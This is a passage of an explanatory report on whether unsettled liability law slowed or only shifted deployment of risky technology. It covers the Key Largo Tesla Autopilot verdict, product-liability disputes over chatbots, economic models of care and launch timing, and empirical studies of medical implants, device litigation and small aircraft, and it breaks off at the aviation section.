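# Did Unsettled Liability Slow Risky AI Deployment or Only Shift It?

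## The legal questions left open, and what slowing or shifting deployment means

Liability law determines who pays when a product or activity injures someone. In the United States, judges make most of it case by case, after the harm has happened, and each state has its own version. Driverless cars, commercial drones and AI software arrived before courts had settled who was liable when they caused harm. For years, carmakers, lawyers and officials warned that this uncertainty would keep driverless cars off the road. Whether it did depends on what firms launched, when and where they launched it, and who bore the risk. The answer matters for current proposals to govern the most capable AI models through liability.

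### A crash in Key Largo

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S along a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance package, switched on. Autopilot steers within the lane, keeps a distance from the car ahead, and holds the car to 45 miles per hour on a road like that. McGee pressed the accelerator and went up to 62, then dropped a phone and reached down for it. The car's sensors detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but the car sounded no warning about them and did not brake. It hit the Tahoe, which struck two people, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. This account comes from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the ruling that sent the case to a jury.

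The victims' side sued McGee, who had told the emergency operator "I wasn't looking", and settled, Fortune (2025) reported. It also sued Tesla, and in August 2025 a Miami jury put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla. The verdict against Tesla was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish the defendant, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed.

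Three bodies of rules could apply to a case like this. Under negligence, a person or company pays for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care, such as by taking one's eyes off the road at 62 miles per hour. Under strict liability, the defendant pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that American courts reserve strict liability for a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, and rarely add to the list. Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers answer for harm from defective products. Lawyers often call it strict, but parts of it closely resemble negligence.

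Much then depends on the meaning of "defective", for which Florida courts use two tests. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in any way the maker could reasonably foresee. Under the risk-utility test, the injured person must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe.

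In the Key Largo case, the consumer-expectations test concerns what buyers thought Autopilot was. McGee expected it to stop for a parked car, but the owner's manual restricted the steering feature to fully attentive drivers on highways and limited-access roads. The risk-utility test concerns the engineering. The plaintiffs said Cadillac's Super Cruise already would not run outside the conditions it was built for, while Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads its own manual ruled out. They also pointed out that in three months the car had locked Autopilot 23 times for inattention, and that McGee had often got it back by pulling over, shifting into Park and setting off again. Tesla replied that its design matched 2019 industry standards, which let the driver decide when to use the system.

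The choice of legal test can decide a case. Axelrad (2026) describes a California suit, *Harcourt v. Tesla*, in which a two-year-old climbed into a parked Model X with the key fob inside and drove it into the child's mother. The mother relied on the consumer-expectations test. In March 2026 the appeal court held that the test did not apply, and she lost.

Tesla's liability also depends on whether the victim was the driver. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, and that in most states a driver who bore 67% of the fault would collect nothing. So Tesla might owe either $243 million or nothing for the same car, design and split of blame.

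### Questions that stayed open

Crash suits against Tesla seldom reach a jury because they often end in dismissal or settlement. In June 2026, the company settled a suit over a pedestrian's death in Arizona in 2023 that involved its Full Self-Driving software, as Chen (2026) reported in *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving*. A settlement produces no ruling that later victims or manufacturers can rely on. Van der Merwe and colleagues say that the vast majority of viable injury claims settle before judgment, and that the rest can take years or decades. This is a large part of why the questions below stayed open while people were getting hurt.

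One open question is whether software is legally a product or a service. An injured person can sue any firm in the supply chain over a defect in a product, but usually has to prove a lack of reasonable care if the software is a service, according to Gabison and Xian's *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025). In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues thought software was usually not a product unless it was built into a physical one, such as a car. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida let a product claim go ahead against the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy. The company had argued that its chatbot was software and not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. The National Law Review reports that the court treated the app as a product because the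 complaint was about its design features.

That ruling came early in the case, before any trial, and it does not bind other courts. In October 2026 OpenAI was still arguing, in suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. A commentary from the think tank AEI argues that if the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech, most injury claims would probably fail whether or not the chatbot is a product.

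For cars, the old question is who counts as the driver. The engineering body SAE grades automation by level: at Level 2 a human must supervise throughout, at Level 3 the human may look away but must take over on request, and at Level 4 the car needs no human within set conditions. *A Survey of Legal Issues* (Crane, Logue and Pilz, 2017) records that in February 2016 the federal road safety agency wrote to Google explaining how it interpreted "driver" in several safety standards. Those standards govern how companies build cars and don't settle who pays after a crash. Mercedes, Google and Volvo had already said, in October 2015, that they would accept fault for crashes of their autonomous vehicles. Even at Level 2, where the human's duty is clearest, the Key Largo jury gave the manufacturer a third of the blame.

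Drones raise the old question of how much of the air above a property its owner controls. In *United States v. Causby* (1946), the Supreme Court rejected the idea that a landowner's title extends upward without limit, but held that the owner controls as much of the air as he or she can occupy or use along with the land. The Court did not set a height in feet. Small commercial drones in the United States generally fly below 400 feet, where it is unclear whether a flight over a back garden is a trespass.

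Causation is also hard to prove. In the Key Largo case, the plaintiffs' expert, Mary Cummings, could not say whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency brake or the brake had failed by itself, because the systems depended on each other in a way that was "opaque". Florida law requires proof that the defect was, more likely than not, a substantial factor in the injury. The judge let the claim go to trial without an explanation of what the software did in the final seconds, because the experts could also point to design choices that plausibly made drivers complacent, such as where Autopilot would engage and how it checked on the driver.

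Harm is harder to trace to a chatbot. Many things contribute to a suicide, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that a person may never learn that a criminal used an AI system to steal their bank login.

The last open question is how to divide liability among the developer that builds a system, the deployer that puts it to use and the person using it. Gabison and Xian consider this for AI agents, software that plans and carries out tasks for someone. The provider might be liable as the maker of a defective product, and a business that delegates work to an agent might be liable for choosing it carelessly or failing to supervise it. The parties can divide the loss by contract, but Gabison and Xian argue that legislators and courts must first clarify who is liable for what by default. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to disagree about whether a developer is liable for a criminal's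 use of its model, as they already disagree about gun manufacturers' liability for mass shootings.

### Doubt about liability and the size of the bill

Liability uncertainty is doubt about whether a firm will have to pay for harm, under what legal test, and how much. The Key Largo case involved all three doubts, and the punitive award made up more than four-fifths of the final bill. Uncertainty is distinct from the level of liability, which is usually measured as expected liability, the probability of having to pay multiplied by the amount.

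Suppose a carmaker expects ten serious crashes a year. Under a settled rule, it owes $5 million per crash, or $50 million a year. Now suppose the law is unsettled, and courts are equally likely to blame only drivers or to charge the carmaker $10 million per crash. Its expected liability is still $50 million a year, but it will actually owe either nothing or $100 million. If courts then settle on $10 million per crash, the uncertainty ends and expected liability doubles to $100 million a year. A large firm that cares only about average liability should treat the first two situations alike, but a firm that a $100 million bill would bankrupt probably won't.

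Legal uncertainty can even reduce a firm's expected loss. Suppose the carmaker has only $40 million in assets. It loses all $40 million under the settled $50 million rule, but under the even gamble it loses that much only half the time, for an expected loss of $20 million. Lawyers call a firm that cannot cover its damages judgment-proof, and clearer law may leave such a firm worse off.

Most of the public argument treats the size of liability and uncertainty about it as one problem. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other trade groups joined, supports Tesla's appeal and forecasts that manufacturers will drop innovative features for fear of "massive, unpredictable damages verdicts". Massive and unpredictable are separate complaints with separate remedies. A cap on punitive damages would reduce awards but might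 leave it unclear when a Level 2 system is defective. An appeal ruling that spelled out what a driver-monitoring system must do could remove much of the uncertainty but leave awards high. The forecast also comes from businesses and insurers with a stake in the result, so it is better evidence of what they want than of what manufacturers will do.

### Delay, shift, redesign or no effect

"Liability held the technology back" could describe several different events, and each would leave a different trace.

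| Outcome | What the firm does | What the launch record should look like |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Keeps the product off the market until the legal risk looks acceptable | Earlier launches where the law is settled, and a jump after a court or legislature settles it |
| Shift | Launches in another place, sells the product under another classification, or leaves the loss with someone else | A similar total, in different places, forms or hands |
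| Safer redesign | Launches, but with limits or safeguards it would otherwise skip | Similar dates and places, with tighter limits where firms expect to pay more |
| No effect | Decides on other grounds | Launches that follow technology, permits, cost and demand, and don't move when liability law changes |

Shift is the easiest of these to misread. Suppose two states would each have had ten launches, but one clarifies its law and three launches move there from the other, making the totals thirteen and seven. Difference-in-differences, a standard statistical method, compares the change in the state with the new law against the change in the state without it. It would estimate an effect of six launches, even though the law added none overall. Shifts of form are harder to see than shifts between states, because the launch still happens on the same streets. For example, a company might sell a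 system as Level 2, with the human formally in charge, when it could have sold it as Level 3.

Redesign can be mistaken for delay. If Tesla had confined Autopilot to the highways named in its manual, the feature would have covered fewer miles of road, and deployment measured in miles would have looked slower. The restriction would also have been the kind of precaution that liability is meant to encourage.

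Rulings against AI firms could help separate the effect of uncertainty about liability from the effect of its expected size. If launches rise after such a ruling, lower expected liability can't be the reason, whereas after a ruling in the firms' favour, either reduced uncertainty or lower expected liability could explain the rise. Increases after adverse rulings are therefore worth looking for, though few courts settle one question cleanly without changing anything else.

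### Other gates

A gate is any condition a firm must meet before it deploys a product. Acceptable legal risk is one gate. The product also has to work, someone has to insure it, customers have to want it at the price, and in many places a regulator has to approve it. The firm must meet all of these conditions, so the deployment date depends on whichever is met last, and the others may not affect it.

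California's experience in 2015 shows why it is hard to tell whether unsettled liability shifted deployment. In December, the state's motor vehicle department, which had previously regulated only testing, published draft permit rules for public use of autonomous cars. Crane and colleagues recount that one headline called the draft great for Texas. Google was testing in both states. If it had then launched in Texas first, California's permit rules would have been enough to explain the choice, since liability was uncertain in both states. The cause is even harder to identify with insurance. An insurer that refuses to cover a driverless fleet may be worried about the courts, or it may simply lack the crash data to set a price.

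Deployment can also make the law clearer. Courts settle liability questions when cases reach them, and cases come from products already in use, so a place with many deployed systems will tend to develop clearer law over time. Someone who finds clear law and many launches together could easily conclude that the law led to the launches.

The largest gap in the evidence is the products that were never released. When a company launches something that hurts people, the records can be very detailed. The Key Largo ruling runs to 98 pages and gives the time of a dashboard alert to the thousandth of a second. When a company drops a feature on its lawyers' advice, there is no launch date or lawsuit, and the advice is normally confidential, so the only evidence left is what executives choose to say. The reasons for design decisions can be unclear even for products that were released. Super Cruise had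 limits on where it would run, and nothing in the Key Largo ruling shows whether General Motors set them for legal or engineering reasons.

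## What economic models predict

Firms rarely explain why they dropped or limited a product, so economists have mostly relied on models. They assume a firm maximises profit and work out how it would respond to a given liability rule.

### Care when the legal standard is uncertain

In the standard model, a firm chooses how much to spend on care, x. An accident happens with probability p(x), which falls as the firm spends more, and causes harm H. If the firm paid for every accident, its total cost would be x + p(x)·H. That is also the total cost to society, so the firm would pick the amount of care that is best overall. When the law is unsettled, the firm pays only if a court finds it liable, which happens with probability q(x). It then minimises:

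x + p(x)·q(x)·H

Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, showed that uncertainty about legal standards pushes a firm in opposite directions. A firm that might not be held liable for an accident doesn't get the full benefit of preventing it, so it tends to spend too little on care. But extra care reduces both the chance of an accident and the chance that the firm is held liable if one happens, and this can make the firm spend too much.

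At the level of care that is best for society, one more dollar of care prevents one dollar of expected harm. That dollar of care lowers the firm's expected liability by q, the share of the harm it expects to pay for, plus the expected harm p·H times the fall in q. If the total is more than a dollar, the firm takes more care than is best for society, and if it is less, the firm takes too little.

Suppose an accident does $10 million of harm and the firm can spend up to $3 million on care. The table shows expected costs in millions of dollars for two cases. In the first, courts hold the firm liable 60% of the time whatever it spends. In the second, the chance of liability drops from 100% to 90%, 70% and then 10% as spending rises.

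| Spending on care | Chance of accident | Cost to society | Firm's cost, chance of liability fixed at 60% | Firm's cost, chance of liability falls with care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 30% | 4.0 | **2.8** | 3.7 |
| 2 | 18% | **3.8** | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 12% | 4.2 | 3.7 | **3.1** |

Society does best when the firm spends $2 million on care. The firm spends $1 million if its care makes no difference in court and $3 million if it makes a large difference.

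The open questions about AI products fall on both sides of this divide. Whether a chatbot is a "product" doesn't depend on how safe its developer makes it, so doubt about that question pushes developers towards too little care. Calfee and Craswell put the defence that the victim was also at fault in the same group, since the firm's own care doesn't change how much the defence lowers its chance of paying. That defence matters a great deal for Autopilot, because most of the fatal crashes have killed the driver. Doubt about what counts as a defective design can instead lead to too much care. A carmaker that adds stricter driver monitoring improves its odds under the risk-utility test, so it may restrict its system more than is worthwhile.

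How much care firms take also depends on how courts calculate damages. Under full damages, a firm that falls just short of the standard pays for the whole accident, so it has a strong reason to exceed the standard by a wide margin. Calfee and Craswell found that if the firm paid only for the extra harm its shortfall caused, it would only ever take too little care. They also found that, under full damages, the right penalty multiplier is always smaller than the traditional one, which doubles what wrongdoers pay if they pay only half the time, and that it can be below one. Firms that dislike risk tend even more towards too much care.

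None of this means that a firm will launch later, although extra testing before launch is one way of taking more care. Lobbying for clearer law doesn't show that uncertainty is causing delay, either. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, argue that greater uncertainty may change a firm's care only slightly while directly reducing its profit. They think this is why large companies lobby for clear rules and will even accept worse ones to get them. In their 2017 summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they say that uncertainty harms firms when enforcement is targeted, meaning that enforcement becomes more likely the further a firm departs from the law. A carmaker could therefore sincerely object to unclear law without delaying its launch.

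### The value of waiting

Suppose launching a product costs a firm $50 million, which it can't get back, and brings in $100 million before liability. In a year, a court ruling on who is liable will set the firm's liability at $20 million or $80 million, with equal chance.

If the firm launches now, its expected liability is $50 million and its expected profit is zero. If it waits, it can launch after a favorable ruling and make $30 million, or stay out after an unfavorable one. Waiting is worth $15 million on average, or $13.6 million today at a 10% discount rate, so the firm waits. If the law had already fixed liability at $50 million, the firm would expect to pay the same amount but would gain nothing by waiting.

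Economists have studied this reason for delay since the 1980s. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies it to companies adopting AI. It explains that the value of committing now can depend on the average outcome alone, while the value of waiting grows with the spread of possible outcomes, because a firm that has waited can avoid the bad ones.

The result changes if the firm can avoid part of the liability. The table shows the same launch, in millions of dollars, under two ways of avoiding it.

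| Who bears the liability | Firm's liability after a good or bad ruling | Launch now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm bears all of it | 20 or 80 | 0 | 13.6 |
| Users bear 60% | 8 or 32 | 30 | 27.3 |
| The firm can pay at most 30 | 20 or 30 | 25 | 22.7 |

With either way of reducing its liability, the firm would make money whatever the court decided, so waiting for the ruling would only delay the profit by a year. In this example, legal uncertainty delays the launch only if the firm can't reduce its liability enough, and the reduction needn't be large. The firm launches at once if users bear more than a third of the liability, or if the most it could pay is below about $53 million.

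The example assumes that the ruling arrives on schedule. If the bad ruling would cost $70 million instead of $80 million, launching now is worth $5 million, yet the firm would be willing to wait up to eleven years for a ruling. In practice the ruling may never come, since most injury claims settle and courts can rule only after a crash. No test case will arise if every firm waits for another firm's case to be decided before launching.

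The example also assumes that waiting costs the firm only interest. If waiting would also lose it $14 million, perhaps because a rival launches first, the firm launches immediately.

Companies may also have an option between waiting and launching fully. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a company can run a pilot without committing to a full launch, which is better than only waiting if what the company learns is worth more than the pilot costs. The model deals with uncertainty about how fast AI will improve, but the same logic could apply to uncertainty about the law. If so, companies would run small trials in legally unsettled places and hold back the full launch.

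### When users can carry the loss

The row in which users bear 60% is calculated at an unchanged price, but the price might fall. If buyers understand that they will bear an expected $30 million, they will pay $30 million less. Launching now is then worth nothing again. A launch would make $30 million after a good ruling and lose $30 million after a bad one, so waiting is again worth $13.6 million. Shifting liability to users no longer makes launching now better than waiting, because the lower price cancels what the firm saves in court.

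*The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) builds on this mechanism, arguing that firms often have a reason to make products safer even without product liability, because sales may fall if they don't. According to the survey *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (2015), Polinsky and Shavell conclude that firms should be liable only for harm to third parties. The survey also notes an objection from Goldberg and Zipursky, who think it may be very difficult to distinguish harm to third parties from harm to consumers.

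A firm can shift losses to buyers at little cost when they underestimate the risk. In *Products Liability, Consumer Misperceptions, and Market Power*, Polinsky and Rogerson modelled buyers who underestimate their losses. These buyers purchase more when they bear the damage than they do under strict liability, where the price includes it. A driver who believes, as George McGee did, that Autopilot will stop for a parked car is such a buyer.

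Companies also lose little money by shifting risk onto people who aren't their customers. Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo had not bought the Tesla that hit them, so the risk to them could lower its price only if buyers cared about bystanders or expected to be sued themselves. These models therefore predict the most shifting for products that buyers don't understand and that injure other people.

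The cost of liability can also pass along a supply chain. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyzes what happens when a company that provides an AI model to other businesses becomes liable for accidents. The provider gains a direct reason to invest in safety, but an indirect effect works in the opposite direction, and either effect can be larger. In one version, the provider charges higher access fees, and everyone's safety investment and profits stay the same. Making the developer liable may therefore leave the cost with the deployer.

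### Firms that cannot pay

The other way to avoid full liability in the example is to be judgment-proof, meaning to have too few assets to pay for the harm. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a shortage of assets distorts both a firm's decision to launch and the care it takes. An electric utility with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it can lose only the $100 million. It may also spend too little on the plant's safety.

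The problem is smaller under negligence. If the firm in the $10 million accident example can pay at most $4.5 million, its cheapest choice under strict liability is to spend nothing on care, at an expected cost of $2.25 million. Under a clear negligence rule that requires $2 million of care, the firm can spend the $2 million and owe nothing. That is cheaper, so it takes the level of care that is best for society. An unclear standard weakens this advantage because a careful firm can no longer be sure of owing nothing.

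Firms with few assets also have little reason to insure. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 in assets faces a $100,000 liability, so 70% of the premium for full cover would pay for losses the buyer would never have borne. If such a firm insures, it bears more of the cost of its activity and is less likely to launch something it shouldn't. The effect on how careful it is depends on whether the insurer can check its precautions and set the premium accordingly.

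*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that large firms can be judgment-proof too if the harm is big enough, and cites strong evidence of the effect from studies of environmental liability. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* notes earlier theoretical work showing that firms short of assets sometimes take too much care instead. One reason is that victims can't collect money that a firm has already spent on care. The paper argues that such excessive care can't occur when care makes accidents less severe but not rarer.

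### A model of driverless-car launch

Dawid and Muehlheusser (2020), in *Smart Products*, model both care and launch timing for driverless cars. The one company with the technology decides each year how much to invest in safety and, after launch, what price to charge. Safety accumulates like a stock of knowledge and decays by 7% a year without further investment. Buyers choose between the driverless car and an ordinary one, and they consider only part of their own liability because they have insurance and limited wealth.

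Dawid and Muehlheusser base most of their model's numbers on U.S. data. Ordinary cars cost about $34,800 and have 7.4 accidents a year per 100 cars, with average damage of about $39,200. Only 16% of buyers would prefer a driverless car if the two were equally safe and cost the same.

The first policy modeled makes the company pay a fixed share of the damage from every accident, whether or not it was careful. A share of zero means the same liability that makers of ordinary cars have now. As the share rises, the company launches later and sells fewer cars. It also invests less in safety in the early years, because the payoff depends on how many cars it expects to sell. In the long run, with many cars on the road, a higher share leads to more investment in safety because each avoided accident saves the company more money. For about the first eight years, the company with no extra liability has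 the safest technology. The company with the highest share that still allows a launch takes about 20 years to overtake it.

That highest share is 29%. Above it, the company never invests and the car never appears. At exactly 29%, the car launches after a little over seven years.

The 29% figure deserves less weight than it may seem to. Dawid and Muehlheusser prove that liability can decide whether a company launches a driverless car only when development costs fall in a middle range. If development is cheap enough, the company launches whatever share of liability it bears, and if it is too expensive, the company never launches. They then chose cost figures within the middle range, so their calibration shows only that liability *could* stop driverless cars. Their model also implies that a company that has already built up enough safety knowledge may continue under a share that would have stopped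 it at the start, which suggests that tougher liability deters newcomers more than firms close to launch.

A negligence rule does better in the model. The company pays for all accident damage until its cars reach a set safety standard, and nothing afterwards. It invests heavily to reach the standard, so its cars are safer in the short and medium term than they would be without liability. Long-run safety doesn't improve, because the company has no further incentive from the rule once its cars meet the standard. A stricter standard still means a later launch, but if the standard is very strict, the company launches before meeting it and pays for accidents until it does.

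The negligence standard that produces the greatest overall benefit allows about 8.5 accidents a year per 100 cars, slightly more than ordinary cars have. With no extra liability, the first driverless cars have 12. The benefit of negligence liability therefore comes from delaying the launch until the cars are safer. Dawid and Muehlheusser get similar results when a regulator instead bans sales of cars below a minimum safety level.

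In their model, however, the law is certain, and the company knows from the start what share of the damage it must pay for or what standard it must meet. The model therefore supports the claim that *heavy* liability can delay or stop a launch, while the argument that *unsettled* liability does so rests on the value of waiting.

### What could prove the models wrong

Competition would probably shorten the delays. The company in Dawid and Muehlheusser's model has no rival, so it can take seven years to launch without losing customers. Concern for reputation makes avoiding liability less attractive, because a company can lose sales and investors after a crash even when it owes no damages. Even a firm with few assets may care about that. A permit can also be the last thing a company needs before it launches. The models don't let the firm move to another state or sell a car as Level 2, which are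 the ways of avoiding liability that matter most for the record of launches.

Some of the predictions are specific enough to test. One is that launches jump once a court settles the law, though this depends on how much liability the court imposes. In the worked example, the firm never launches after the bad ruling, so a drop in launches after a severe defeat would fit the theory. A moderate defeat is a better test. Suppose liability could turn out to be $10 million, $48 million or $77 million, with equal chance. The average is $45 million, and the firm waits. A ruling of $48 million would be worse than that average, but the firm would launch because it would know that it won't owe $77 million.

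The order in which firms launch is another test of the models. Where the law is unsettled, firms that can leave the loss with users or have little to lose should launch first, and rich firms that keep the liability should launch last. In 2015 Mercedes, Google and Volvo promised to accept fault for crashes, which doesn't fit this prediction easily. But the promises exposed them to little liability at the time, because none of them was selling autonomous cars to the public. What the companies launched later, and on what terms, is stronger evidence.

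Researchers can test whether buyers notice the risk by checking whether the same car sells for more when its maker accepts liability for crashes. Dawid and Muehlheusser's model predicts that places with tougher liability will get later launches but safer first models. If the cars arrive later but crash records show they are no safer, the model is wrong about what firms do with the extra time.

The prediction about care is much harder to refute. In Calfee and Craswell's model, an uncertain standard can lead firms to take too much care or too little, so almost any level of safety spending fits it. Testing it would require estimating how much extra care improves a firm's chances in court, which is hard because so few cases reach a verdict.

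## Statistical studies of liability changes in medical devices, aircraft and cloud computing

A lawsuit or new law occasionally changes who pays for harm in one industry but not in a similar one, which lets economists compare the two. They have done so only a few times. *When does product liability risk chill innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) identifies only two earlier empirical studies linking liability to innovation, one of them by Galasso and Luo themselves. Most of the evidence comes from medical devices, with one case each from small aircraft and cloud computing.

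### How one supplier's lawsuits reached other implant makers

In the 1980s, Vitek was the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints. The Food and Drug Administration approved its implant in 1983, and many surgeons began using it. A few years later, the implants started to break apart inside patients. After Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990, patients and their spouses, 1,605 people in all, filed 651 lawsuits in more than 40 states against DuPont, which had supplied the polymer.

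Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and DuPont had earned a total of a few thousand dollars from the jaw implants. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but winning took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

DuPont stopped selling to makers of permanent implants, which stay in the body for more than 30 days. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning, facing lawsuits over silicone breast implants, did the same in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60% of material suppliers said they were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly for fear of lawsuits. Many of the others would sell only to a buyer that promised to cover their legal losses and could prove it had the insurance and assets to do so. Stopping these sales cost the suppliers almost nothing, because implants brought in about 0.005% of what they earned from other industries.

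Galasso and Luo built a simple model of this decision. Suppose implant makers would pay various amounts for a unit of polymer, up to $1. With no liability, the supplier's most profitable price is 50 cents, and half the makers buy. If each unit brings an expected 60 cents in legal costs, the best price is 80 cents and only a fifth of them buy. Once the expected legal costs pass $1 a unit, no price is profitable, so the supplier stops selling to implant makers. They then can't get the polymer, even if their own liability hasn't changed. The supplier keeps inventing new polymers because sales to its other customers are enough to pay for the research.

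To test the model, they sorted 46,645 medical device patents filed between 1985 and 1995 into about 2,700 narrow classes. They compared the classes made up mostly of implants with the rest, before and after Vitek's bankruptcy. They left out jaw and breast implants because patient demand might have fallen and the makers faced lawsuits of their own.

After 1990, implant classes averaged 0.56 fewer patents a year than they would have if they had kept pace with other devices, a 36% drop from the expected 1.54. Patenting in the two groups had followed similar trends before 1990, and by 1995 the gap was nearly 0.9 patents a year. The drop appeared among both large and small firms, and among both valuable and minor patents. Polymer patenting didn't fall, even at DuPont.

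Patents are several steps away from deployment, and applications to the FDA to sell a device are closer. In the riskiest class of devices, applications for implants fell by about half relative to other products, though this estimate is less precise than the one for patents.

Two checks support the supply explanation. Hospital records show no drop in implant operations relative to other operations, so patients had not turned away from implants. Foreign implant makers faced the same American product liability law when they sold in the United States but could more easily buy polymer from foreign suppliers, and their patenting fell significantly less than that of American firms.

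The lost work doesn't seem to have gone elsewhere. Galasso and Luo estimate that companies moving their research from implants to other devices account for at most 17% of the effect. Among British patents granted to non-American applicants, the number of implant patents didn't change measurably relative to other devices. It might have risen if foreign inventors had taken up the work Americans abandoned.

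The study doesn't show whether suppliers left because the liability was large or because it was uncertain. Its model combines expected damages, legal fees and the supplier's dislike of risk and uncertainty into a single number, and Vitek's collapse made all of these worse. DuPont's record suggests that legal fees alone could have driven suppliers out. Courts already had doctrines protecting suppliers of raw materials, and DuPont kept winning, but its defence cost thousands of times what the sales had brought in, so even a supplier certain of winning every trial would have had good reason to stop selling.

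Congress addressed that cost in August 1998 with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, after senators filibustered earlier bills in 1992 and 1994 and President Clinton vetoed a broader product liability bill in 1996. The Act lets a supplier of raw materials or bulk components get out of an implant suit early if it took no part in designing, testing or making the implant and its material was not itself defective. Over the next 18 years, the Act came up in five cases, and the supplier won each time.

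Implant patenting by American firms caught up with patenting of other devices four or five years after the Act. Galasso and Luo treat this as only suggestive evidence of the Act's effect. Device makers had also been looking for substitute materials and offering suppliers better contracts and insurance, so the Act may explain only part of the recovery. There was no burst of extra patents, which would have suggested that firms were resuming postponed projects, so Galasso and Luo conclude that the earlier decline was a real loss rather than a delay.

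### Launches while lawsuits ran

DuPont had not made the implants that failed, but the defendants in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) are the manufacturers themselves. The paper follows 45 leading device companies across 2,089 product categories from 1995 to 2020, and counts an application to the FDA as a launch. When many people in different states sue over the same product, federal courts can put the cases before one judge, a procedure called multidistrict litigation. The data include 37 multidistrict litigations, with 215,483 individual cases against 16 of the companies.

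In a product category that was litigated at some point, a company had a 37% chance of filing at least one application in a year without active suits. While the suits ran, the chance was about 40% lower, or roughly 22%. The suits lasted about seven years on average, so the typical defendant had about one fewer year with a new product in that category. Other companies selling in the category also launched fewer products, but the drop was smaller. Launches did not drop in neighbouring categories, and patenting did not slow.

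This looks much more like delay than the implant case does. The companies kept inventing but held back launches. Launches fell soon after the suits began and stayed down by about the same amount until the suits ended, however long they lasted. If the companies had only needed time to develop something safer, launches should have recovered while the longer suits continued. Launches returned to their earlier level around the second year after the suits ended, and in one regression they rose above it, as they would if companies were releasing products they had held back.

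A company may hold back during a suit for two reasons. The trial may reveal what safety standard its next device will have to meet, so the company waits to find out. The other reason has little to do with unsettled law. In some states, plaintiffs can use a redesign as evidence that the old version was defective, so lawyers advise companies to be careful about changing a product during a suit. Galasso and Luo heard this worry from people in the industry, but they can't tell from their data how much of the delay comes from each reason. They also found no significant difference between suits that companies won, lost or settled, although few ended in a clear defeat.

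A dangerous device could both prompt lawsuits and deter buyers, in which case launches would fall even if the lawsuits had no effect. Controlling for injury reports and recalls barely changes the 40% estimate. However, comparing devices only with their closest technological relatives halves it and leaves it only weakly significant, so 40% may be too high.

Two changes in regulation give better evidence that the suits themselves matter. Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA let manufacturers of about 100 types of device file injury reports in bulk, in a database it did not publish. Published reports made lawsuits more likely, but the 5.8 million hidden ones did not, so some products drew fewer suits because lawyers couldn't see the injuries. In 2008, the Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* that devices approved through the FDA's strictest review are protected from many state-law claims, and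 litigation over those devices dropped. Galasso and Luo used each change to isolate differences in litigation that weren't caused by how dangerous the products were, and again found that litigation reduced launches.

Devices launched during and after the suits had fewer and less serious injury reports than those launched before, and defendants appeared to put more of their research into safety. In Dawid and Muehlheusser's model of driverless cars, a negligence rule also leads to later launches and safer products.

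The lawsuits involved only 28 of the 2,089 categories, and all the companies were big enough to survive years of litigation. Each already sold something in the category before the suits began. The study doesn't show what a start-up would do before its first launch.

### Ordinary levels of liability

Both studies look at firms under exceptional legal pressure. At ordinary levels, more liability seems to go with more research. Viscusi and Moore, in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), compared large American manufacturers by their liability costs. Firms with higher costs did more research relative to sales at low and moderate cost levels, but less at very high levels. At the sample average, liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15%.

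That comparison is between firms in the 1980s and doesn't measure their response to any change in the law. Companies that do a lot of research may also make newer and riskier products that cost more to insure. A 2017 study by Galasso and Luo points the same way and better isolates the effect of liability. They compared states that had reduced doctors' malpractice liability with states that hadn't, and found that medical device patenting fell in the states that had reduced it. Doctors who worry about lawsuits have a reason to buy equipment that makes injuries less likely, so cutting their liability also cuts demand for that equipment.

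The implant case shows that whether liability costs are "very high" depends on how much the product is worth to the firm. DuPont could easily afford $40 million over ten years, but it left because the sales that exposed it to those costs were worth so little. A smaller cost could drive out a supplier with even less to gain, while a carmaker may accept far higher costs if the product is central to its business.

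### Small aircraft and the 1994 Act

General aviation, which covers all civil flying outside the commercial airlines, is the standard American example of lawsuits destroying an industry. Manufacturers shipped 18,000 aircraft in 1978 and 928 in 1994, according to *General Aviation* (2001), a report by GAO, Congress's investigative agency. The industry's annual spending on liability claims and defence rose from $24 million to $210 million over the decade to 1986.

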